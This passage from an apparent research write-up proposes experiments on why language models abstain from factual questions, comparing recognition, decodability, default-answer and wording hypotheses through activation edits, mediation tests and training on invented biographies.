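1. Use one group of musicians to find the directions in the subject state that carry the instrument, and a direction that separates real musicians from invented ones. Remove any overlap with this familiarity direction from the instrument directions.
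2. Ask about a second group of musicians whose instruments the model knows, with a prompt that permits refusal. Replace the instrument component of each subject state with the average over musicians: s′ = s + P(s̄ − s). Here s̄ is the average state, and P keeps only the part along the instrument directions.
3. Repeat the replacement at every later layer, because attention can copy information about the subject from any of them.
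4. Run the edited model again with a prompt that requires an answer. It should now name the right instrument no more often than a guess would, but still give the right birthplace, and the familiarity signal should be unchanged.
5. Compare the refusal rate with the rate before the edit, and with the rate after edits of the same size along random directions.

In the toy model, averaging Gould's state (0.9, 0.1) and Miles Davis's state (0.1, 0.9) gives (0.5, 0.5). Replacing Gould's instrument component with this average raises his entropy from 0.47 to 0.83 and leaves his familiarity at 1. The decodability hypothesis predicts more refusals, while the other three predict no change because the subject is still familiar, the relation still has a default and the question is the same.

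The reverse experiment changes how familiar the subject seems while preserving the model's representation of the instrument. The researcher moves Gould's state along the familiarity direction to the average value for invented musicians, then checks that "piano" is as easy to decode as before. The recognition hypothesis predicts more refusals, while the decodability hypothesis predicts no increase. But making a subject seem unfamiliar also reduced Gemma 2 2B's attention to the name, which could make the answer less certain at the last position. To prevent this, the researcher would have to hold the attention weights at their values from the unedited run.

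A further test would copy Gould's instrument component into Busu Bobaka's state. Bobaka would remain unfamiliar to the model, but "piano" would now be easy to decode from his state. If the model stops refusing and answers "piano", that would support the decodability hypothesis. If it keeps refusing, recognition probably matters more than decodability.

Testing facts about CEOs requires a different intervention because nobody has found a set of directions that encodes a company's CEO. One option is to edit the last position, where attention brings in information from the company's name. The researcher could replace that information with its average over other companies, which would remove most of what distinguishes this company, including its CEO. The researcher would then restore the familiarity component and run the same checks. This intervention is cruder because it may also remove other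 information about the company.

Testing the default-answer hypothesis requires removing the default. In the toy model with a fixed refusal score of 0.2, the invented musician gets "piano" with a score of 0.4. Without the default offset, the best score falls to 0.1 and the model refuses, while Gould still gets "piano" with 1.8 and the obscure trumpeter still gets "trumpet" with 0.5. The corresponding edit in a real model would subtract the average output state for known musicians at the last position. This might also remove the information that the answer should be an instrument, so the result would be informative only if the model still answered correctly about Gould.

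### Testing whether the effect passes through uncertainty

Even if removing the attribute makes a model refuse more often, something other than uncertainty might cause the extra refusals. A mediation test could check this, using a probe to measure the model's internal uncertainty. Researchers could train the probe at the last token of the question to predict how much the model's answers vary when it has to answer. Because the training data would contain no refusals, the direction the probe learns would be less likely to represent a tendency to refuse.

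Suppose a model refuses 10 percent of questions before the edit and 50 percent after it (these numbers are invented). The researcher then repeats the edited run but resets the uncertainty component to its value from the unedited run. If refusals fall to 18 percent, the reset undoes 32 of the 40 percentage points the edit added, or 80 percent of the effect. If changing a random direction by the same amount lowers the rate from 50 to 46 percent, 4 of those 32 points may have nothing to do with uncertainty.

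Kumaran and colleagues estimated mediation from regressions, using a measure that nearly determined whether Gemma abstained. Resetting a separate signal would avoid that circularity. Their statistical methods are still a useful template. They compared each steered run with the unsteered run for the same question, so differences in question difficulty couldn't produce the effect. They also computed confidence intervals by resampling whole questions 1,000 times, keeping each question's steered runs together. Treating those runs as independent would make the estimates look too precise.

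### Training studies with controlled facts

Nobody knows exactly how often an existing model's training text stated a fact, or in how many ways. Lu and colleagues list the unknown frequency of each relation among the factors they couldn't control for. Training a model on invented facts removes this problem because the researchers write all the relevant text.

Many such studies follow *Physics of Language Models* (2023), which created 100,000 invented people and described each in six sentences, with about 50 possible templates per sentence. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues adapted the method to track what a model learns during training. Their main model had 44 million parameters. For each person, they reserved some templates for testing, so the model couldn't succeed by repeating a sentence it had seen.

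Their model first learned how common each attribute value was, which it did quickly, then stopped improving for a while, and finally began to learn facts about individuals. During the pause, it performed about as well as an ideal model that had information about overall distributions, such as that of birthplaces, but not about individuals. As soon as it began to learn about individuals, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people who weren't in the training text.

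This result matters for the default-answer hypothesis because a model that applied only a general default to a new person would keep predicting the overall distribution. Zucchet and colleagues' model instead favoured particular wrong values, so its answers must have depended on something in the new names. But it was still less confident about new people than about those it had seen. That difference in confidence could support refusal, although Zucchet and colleagues measured the model's predictions and didn't train it to refuse.

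### Surname cues and refusal training

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) included refusal training in their study, *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They generated 20,000 invented people with six attributes each. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined the value of an attribute. Otherwise, they drew the value at random. For example, surname is unrelated to birthplace when ρ is 0 and almost always predicts it when ρ is 0.9.

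They trained models on texts about 10,000 of these people, using 50 templates each, and then on questions and answers about half of them. They also added questions about people who weren't in the training texts, with "I don't know" as the answer. They tested recall on the other 5,000 people from the texts, whose questions the models hadn't seen, and refusal on another 5,000 unknown people. The unknown people's names followed the same distribution as the known people's, so an unusual surname couldn't reveal who was unknown.

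As ρ rose, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people and gave fewer correct answers about known ones. Increasing model size from about 100 million to 1 billion parameters didn't prevent this. In a more detailed analysis, nearly all of the lost accuracy on known people came from unnecessary refusals rather than wrong answers. A strong surname cue therefore made the models worse at choosing which people to answer questions about, rather than simply more willing to answer.

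The fall in refusals fits the default-answer hypothesis, except that the surname, rather than the relation, supplies the default. At high ρ, the models' fabricated answers about unknown people usually matched the value linked to the surname. But the decodability hypothesis also predicts this result if researchers measure uncertainty by how sharply the name determines an answer. If a surname gives the right birthplace nine times out of ten, a fairly confident guess about a new person with that surname is reasonable, even though the refusal training counts it as wrong.

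Recognition may have changed too. When surnames predict most facts, a model needs to memorise less about each person, so known and unknown people may look more alike to it. Wang and colleagues created unknown people by changing the middle names of known ones, then used linear probes and measures of confidence to try to tell answers about the two groups apart. Both worked less well as ρ rose, which is consistent with this explanation. The experiment shows that changing the training text can change refusal, but it doesn't isolate which internal signal caused the change.

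A simplified model in the same paper explains why confidence fails here. It divides the possible inputs into three regions. The label is +1 for 99 percent of inputs in the first region, −1 for 99 percent in the second, and equally likely to be either in the third. For certain forms of regression, the absolute value of the prediction for a new input approaches 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 in the first two regions and 0 in the third. A rule that flags predictions with an absolute value below 0.5 will therefore catch new inputs in the third region and miss those in the first two. The theorem covers only those forms of regression, but the reasoning also applies to a model that has learned to guess from surnames.

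Wang and colleagues also found that training a model to refuse questions about some attributes of unknown people, such as their birthplaces, didn't make it refuse questions about others, such as their universities. If refusal depended only on whether the model recognised the person, it should have carried over. This is good evidence that recognition alone doesn't determine refusal in these small models, though the result may not apply to large assistants trained to refuse many kinds of question.

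They also made one question template more common in refusal examples than in examples with an answer. As this link grew stronger, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people and became less accurate on known people. They had probably learned to refuse the template, so they refused questions about known people that used it and answered questions about unknown people that didn't.

A description in an ordinary question can also prompt a default answer. When Wang and colleagues tested existing models on SimpleQA, one question asked which academic society had elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. A model answered "Association for Computing Machinery", but the right answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. On Wikipedia, "computer scientist" is much more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one. Experiments therefore need to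 vary such descriptions separately from the relation.

### A larger model trained on known sources

*It's All Training* (2026) applies a similar idea to models for general use. The researchers generated all of the training text from about 58,700 Wikipedia articles and some other documents, so they knew which subjects it was based on. Their largest model has 13 billion parameters, with about 1 billion active per token. When asked what it knew about a subject, it abstained for 20 percent of subjects from the source articles and for 67 percent of 600 subjects that weren't among them. A model of similar active size trained on web text abstained for only 7 percent of the 600, but its training text probably covered many of them.

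The 67 percent figure fits the recognition hypothesis, but the model's training also encouraged abstention, because a fifth of the questions generated to teach it facts called for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer. The groups also differed in more than whether the model had seen them, since the source articles were mostly ones that Wikipedia editors consider especially important, while the 600 other subjects were not. Finally, the question was too general to test whether the model refuses when it recognises a subject but lacks one particular fact.

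### A design that separates recognition from missing facts

In the invented biographies described above, a person the model has seen comes with all six attributes, so recognising the person goes together with having the facts. An experiment on refusal should vary them separately. The table shows one possible design, with illustrative numbers:

| Invented person | Sentences about the person | Sentences stating the instrument | Phrasings of that fact |
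|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, fact stated in many ways | 200 | 100 | 20 |
| Familiar, fact stated in one way | 200 | 100 | 1 |
| Familiar, fact rarely stated | 200 | 1 | 1 |
| Familiar, fact missing | 200 | 0 | – |
| Barely mentioned, fact stated | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Never mentioned | 0 | 0 | – |

The decodability hypothesis predicts that among the first four people, who are equally familiar, refusals rise as the fact becomes harder to retrieve. The recognition hypothesis predicts about the same refusal rate for all four. The decodability hypothesis also predicts more refusals for the familiar person whose fact is missing than for the barely mentioned person whose fact is stated, while the recognition hypothesis predicts the reverse.

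Earlier studies provide methods for most of this design. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) gives frequent facts several phrasings and rare facts only one, so researchers would have to vary phrasing and frequency separately to measure the effect of phrasing alone. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) uses 25 phrasings for each attribute and holds back 5 for testing. Its 8-layer model recalled every fact after 16,000 training steps, so researchers could train many such models. The model has no MLPs, so researchers would need to add them to study the recall pathway found in most larger models.

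*The Future of Facts* (2026) tests separately whether a model can produce an invented fact and whether it can verify one. After training on sentences saying that Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari, the model has to name the cure, confirm it when asked, and reject a false alternative. A refusal experiment that included both kinds of test would show whether a model that refuses to name an instrument has lost the fact or can still confirm it.

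Researchers can also control defaults and linearity. Suppose every relation has 100 possible answers. The effective number of answers is 100 if all are equally common, but falls to about 12 if one accounts for 60 percent of people and the others are equally common. The default-answer hypothesis predicts fewer refusals about never-mentioned people in the second case. Researchers could vary linearity without changing the facts by fixing the subject vectors at random values in some of the models, as Ravfogel and colleagues did.

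The examples in refusal training affect what refusal can track. If they all concern people never mentioned in earlier training data, the model can do well by detecting unfamiliar names, but if they all concern familiar people with one fact missing, it needs a signal about that fact. Training a separate copy of the model on each kind of example and testing it on the other would show whether the model can use a signal about missing facts and whether it learns to do so without direct training.

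Son and colleagues found that teaching safety refusals before knowledge refusals substantially reduced the model's general ability and how often it answered correctly, while the opposite order preserved both. A study of missing facts should therefore leave out safety training or do it last.

Including the invented facts from the start of training would also be better than adding them to a finished model. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on new people, it quickly lost much of what it had learned about the old ones and was slow to learn the new facts. After such fine-tuning, researchers couldn't assume that the model could still recall facts about a subject it had learned earlier.

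### Controls

Any large enough change to a hidden state can disrupt a model, so researchers should compare each edit with random vectors of the same size. In Qwen3-4B, Itai and colleagues found that random vectors had no effect on refusal, while the directions they built did. They also found that directions from pairs of questions with the same template had larger effects than directions from unrelated datasets. Matched pairs are useful because they keep differences in topic and style out of the direction.

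A direction that changes refusal may be too general to test the hypotheses about missing facts. Itai and colleagues found that steering towards refusal for one reason, such as an unknown subject, also affected refusals for ambiguity or safety. To check for this, researchers should include ambiguous and unsafe questions, along with ordinary questions the model should answer.

Two text-only classifiers, one using the words of the question and the other the form of the name, provide a baseline for the wording hypothesis. If they predict refusals as well as a measure of uncertainty does, the measure adds nothing. Researchers should also match relations by their effective number of answers, because this number affects linearity, entropy and fabrication rates. They need many relations as well as many questions, since 1,000 questions about instruments provide only one example of a linear relation.

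The prompt has to leave room for the refusal rate to change in either direction. In the test by Itai and colleagues, Qwen3-4B refused every unsafe question before any steering, so steering towards refusal couldn't raise the rate. Researchers can use a separate set of questions to choose a prompt that makes the model refuse perhaps 20 to 80 percent of the time. Small changes in wording may be enough. Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B to abstain unless it was more than 100 percent confident, which should make it always abstain. Only 13 of their 20 rewordings of this instruction produced more than 80 percent abstention.

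Researchers should also record the difference in score between the best opening for a refusal and the best opening for an answer. This difference can reveal an effect too small to change the output. It can't replace the refusal rate, because a model may begin as if refusing and then answer anyway.

### Results that would refute each hypothesis

The table gives a result that would refute the strict version of each hypothesis, in which one factor alone explains refusal.

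| Hypothesis | Refuting result |
|---|---|
| Decodability | Removing the attribute from the subject state, with recognition unchanged, doesn't increase refusals |
| Recognition | The model refuses missing facts about familiar subjects much more often than known facts about equally familiar ones |
| Default answer | Removing the default doesn't increase refusals about invented subjects |
| Wording | With the same questions and matched names, the model refuses unknown facts much more often than known ones |

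The results for decodability and default answers both depend on an edit, so a failed edit could also produce them. For example, if the edit doesn't remove the instrument, an unchanged refusal rate isn't evidence about decodability. The checks with required answers therefore have to succeed first.

The experiment also needs enough questions that finding no difference would be evidence against a sizeable effect. With 100 questions in each of two groups and refusal rates near 50 percent, the 95 percent interval for the difference extends about 14 percentage points either way, so the study could miss such an effect. With 1,000 questions in each group, the interval extends about 4 points either way. Asking the same questions before and after the edit would usually narrow the interval further.
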